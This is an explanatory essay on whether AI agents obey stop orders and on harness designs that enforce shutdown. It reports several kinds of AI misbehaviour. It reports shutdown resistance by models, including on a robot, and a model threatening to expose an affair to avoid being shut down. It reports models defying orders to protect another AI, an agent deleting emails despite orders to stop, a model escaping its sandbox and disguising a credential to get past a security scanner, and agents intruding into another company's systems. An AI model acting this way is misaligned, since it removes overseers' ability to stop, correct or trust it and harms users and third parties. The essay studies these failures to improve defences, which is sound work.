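The strict measure also counts some sensible behavior as failure. Many of Gemini's non-compliant actions were attempts to save its results or submit them early, which is roughly what an agent would do if told to "stop when it is safe". The tests require an immediate stop, so they provide little evidence about how long an agent would take to stop safely.

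The setting was also artificial. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, Gemini's reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With the advance instruction, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but the share with such speculation rose to 89%. Thorstad adds that Palisade's study covered a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that after the instructions were made clearer, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4.

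Palisade Research later extended the test to a robot dog in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* A language model controlled the dog as it patrolled a room containing a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation. Ten physical trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that resistance also occurs outside math problems.

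### Orders that agents ignored

More recent models mostly obey a stop request that they can verify. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests at different points in 150 recorded tasks and developer sessions, and recorded how seven models replied. The models could check each request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases when fixing software faults, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% in real developers' sessions.

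The researchers also ran the two sets of benchmark tasks without signatures. In another test, they planted fake shutdown requests, which a model should ignore, in files and query results that the agents read while working on command-line tasks.

| Model, on command-line tasks | Failed to comply, signed request | Failed to comply, unsigned request | Stopped for a planted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
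| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When stop orders aren't signed, a model that stops easily for its operator tends to stop easily for anyone who can write to a file it reads. A harness that blocks new operations avoids this problem because it checks who sent the order and doesn't rely on the model's judgment of it.

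When agents disobeyed on the benchmark tasks, they mostly issued the next command without comment, neither refusing nor asking for more time. When they did give reasons, many prioritized the task or wrote that it was nearly finished. Kimi K3 was told that 95% of the token budget was gone and that it must stop immediately. It treated this as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

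Biyani and colleagues blocked the agents' commands, so they measured the agents' replies, not whether running work stopped. Two judge models easily recognized the benchmark transcripts as tests, while the developer sessions looked much more like real use. If the tested models also noticed, they could behave differently in ordinary work. The method also can't detect an agent that prevents anyone from giving the order to stop. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read in fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

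*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested agents that really ran their commands. The task was a read-only health check of a server, and the halt arrived after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by now, did not stop in any of 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. No agent mentioned the halt when it appeared at the end of a command's output. All 20 agents that received it as a message in the conversation acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same setup.

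A cap of one operation at a time is supposed to create a boundary between operations where an agent can be stopped. These agents were already at such a boundary, because the halt arrived just after a command had finished. The boundary is therefore of little use if the agent decides whether to stop there.

Munirathinam also tested a harness that ended the agent's loop as soon as it detected a halt. On a simulated task with six models, the harness stopped all 120 runs, whereas the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. The design guaranteed this result, because the harness never gave the model another turn after detecting a halt. The result confirms that the code worked, but not that it would stop an agent that can act outside the loop.

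An order to stop can also fail when one agent has to pass it on to another. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes a study by researchers at two University of California campuses, who gave seven models instructions that would shut down another AI. Models sometimes protected the other AI by defying the instructions. An operator who relies on a lead agent to stop its subagents runs this risk at every layer. Limiting the total number of operations across all the agents wouldn't remove the risk, but a harness that sends the order directly to each agent would.

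### Orders that arrived late

Even when the harness enforces a stop order, work that was about to start can still begin. Joshi tested whether a harness started any tool or sent the model any request after accepting a stop. One stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. Another had counted events as coming after the stop when they shared its millisecond. Joshi recommends numbering events in sequence instead of comparing clock times, and repeating the cases most prone to race conditions thirty times. Thirty repetitions have about a 96% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one run in ten.

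*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Every research job that uses a model has an identifier, and the servers that run the models check with Control Room whether that job may continue. The servers can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after someone orders a stop, because they reuse recent authorizations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the servers refuse all requests, which protects against missed stop orders but could interrupt every job at once.

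The delay works like the lifetime of an expiring permission. It can add as much as 35 seconds to the drain time, and an agent that starts an operation every five seconds could start seven more before the order took effect. A cap would help if operations are long. With a cap of two and two ten-minute copy jobs running, the agent usually couldn't start another operation during those 35 seconds.

But stopping the model doesn't stop the job's other code, which keeps running after Control Room marks the job as stopped, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). If the model has already written a script that copies twenty blocks, the script can finish all twenty without further output from the model.

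In the best-known case of a stop order failing in everyday use, the order may have arrived too late or been ignored. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said (Fortune, 2026). She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and stopped it there.

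The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent lost the instruction to ask first when the harness condensed a long conversation to save space, and that Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop. The entry refers to an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds. Neither source makes clear whether the agent read her orders and carried on, or whether the orders waited behind work it was already doing.

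A concurrency cap would hardly have helped Yue. An agent limited to one deletion at a time could still delete 600 emails in ten minutes if each deletion took a second. A limit on how many emails the agent could delete without fresh approval would have protected more of them, if the harness stored that limit outside the conversation. A stop command that worked from her phone and took effect in the harness would also have protected more of them.

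### Work that outlived the order

A cap is most clearly useful against a fault that Khan calls the sibling leak. Suppose the database agent asks in a single step to delete the old records, which needs the manager's approval, and to email the customers, which doesn't. The framework pauses the deletion but sends the emails while the manager is still deciding. If the manager rejects the deletion because the new copy is faulty, customers will already have received emails saying their accounts have moved.

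Khan found this fault in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. When real models ran on unmodified frameworks, the fault occurred every time a model requested such a combination, which happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so they did not trigger the fault.

A cap of one would prevent the leak if the action awaiting approval kept its slot, because the emails couldn't start until the manager had decided. If the waiting action gave up its slot, as programmers often arrange to avoid deadlock, the leak would return. A cap of two would leave room for both the waiting action and the emails, so the leak could still happen.

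In other tests, a tool took effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled, or after a time limit had passed. A cap can limit the number of these orphaned operations, but only if each one counts toward the cap until it actually ends. One framework dealt with the problem more directly by not allowing time limits on tools it couldn't cancel.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that must approve every action with an outside effect, and it holds or rejects those actions while a run is paused or cancelled. It doesn't count operations. It blocked all the measured faults and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop actions that reach the outside world by another route.

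### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. On one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task's own instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the submission. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and later record-setting entries built on its method. Stopping the model after it posted could not have undone these effects.

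In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential and openly explained that it did so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what a session was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. This account is OpenAI's own and gives no rates, and a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original behavior.

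Two of the missed actions are directly relevant to counting operations. In one, the model started a second session of OpenAI's coding agent from inside its own. It used an option that turns off approval checks, though it didn't need to. Only a tree-wide count would have included the inner session's work.

In the other, the model had so many stuck file searches that every new command hung. It then tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. A cap on processes would have stopped the searches from piling up. But without a time limit, the stuck searches would have held all the slots, and the harness would have blocked the cleanup command.

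The serious incidents didn't depend on running many operations at once, so a cap would probably not have prevented them. The pause in access doesn't show how long it took for work already running to end, and neither does a later, larger pause. In September 2026, Business Day's *Agents acting beyond orders prompts OpenAI to pause models* reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions.

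### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In roughly 80% of the incidents in Perez's study, nobody stopped the system. Perez started with about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 for the analysis. Two language models from different companies coded the reports independently, using rules Perez had fixed beforehand.

When a stop was possible but didn't happen, the obstacle for agentic systems and physical harms was mostly a lack of technical means. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional, in that somebody could have intervened in practice but nobody had clear authority to do so. Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous.

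Using two models guards against errors particular to either one, but both are given the same reports and may make the same mistakes. News stories also rarely contain enough detail to judge whether somebody could have stopped a system. If a report doesn't mention a stop, there may still have been one.

In many of these incidents nobody gave a stop order, so the 80% does not measure how often stop orders fail. The database contains harms that somebody noticed and reported, so it would not include an agent that finished its open operations in eight minutes and stopped with its work intact. The finding about technical means also rests partly on incidents involving vehicles and robots, whose problems differ from those of an agent moving customer records. That finding supports building stop controls into the harness, but gives no reason to prefer a cap on open operations to blocking all new ones.

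Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were among 1,200 agents that had set up their own message board during a test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which was responsible for the agents, did not trace the intrusion to them until four days later. A cap on how many operations each agent could have in progress would have done little, because the scale of the intrusion came from the number of agents.

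Incident reports leave out the stops that worked, and controlled tests put models in situations they may recognize as artificial. Drills on deployed agents could provide some of the missing data. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organizations order their agents to stand down, including agents working as a team, and check that the agents have lost access and stopped all activity. An operator who ran these drills under full load, with different caps on operations in progress, could directly measure the drain time, which is how long those operations take to end after a stop order.
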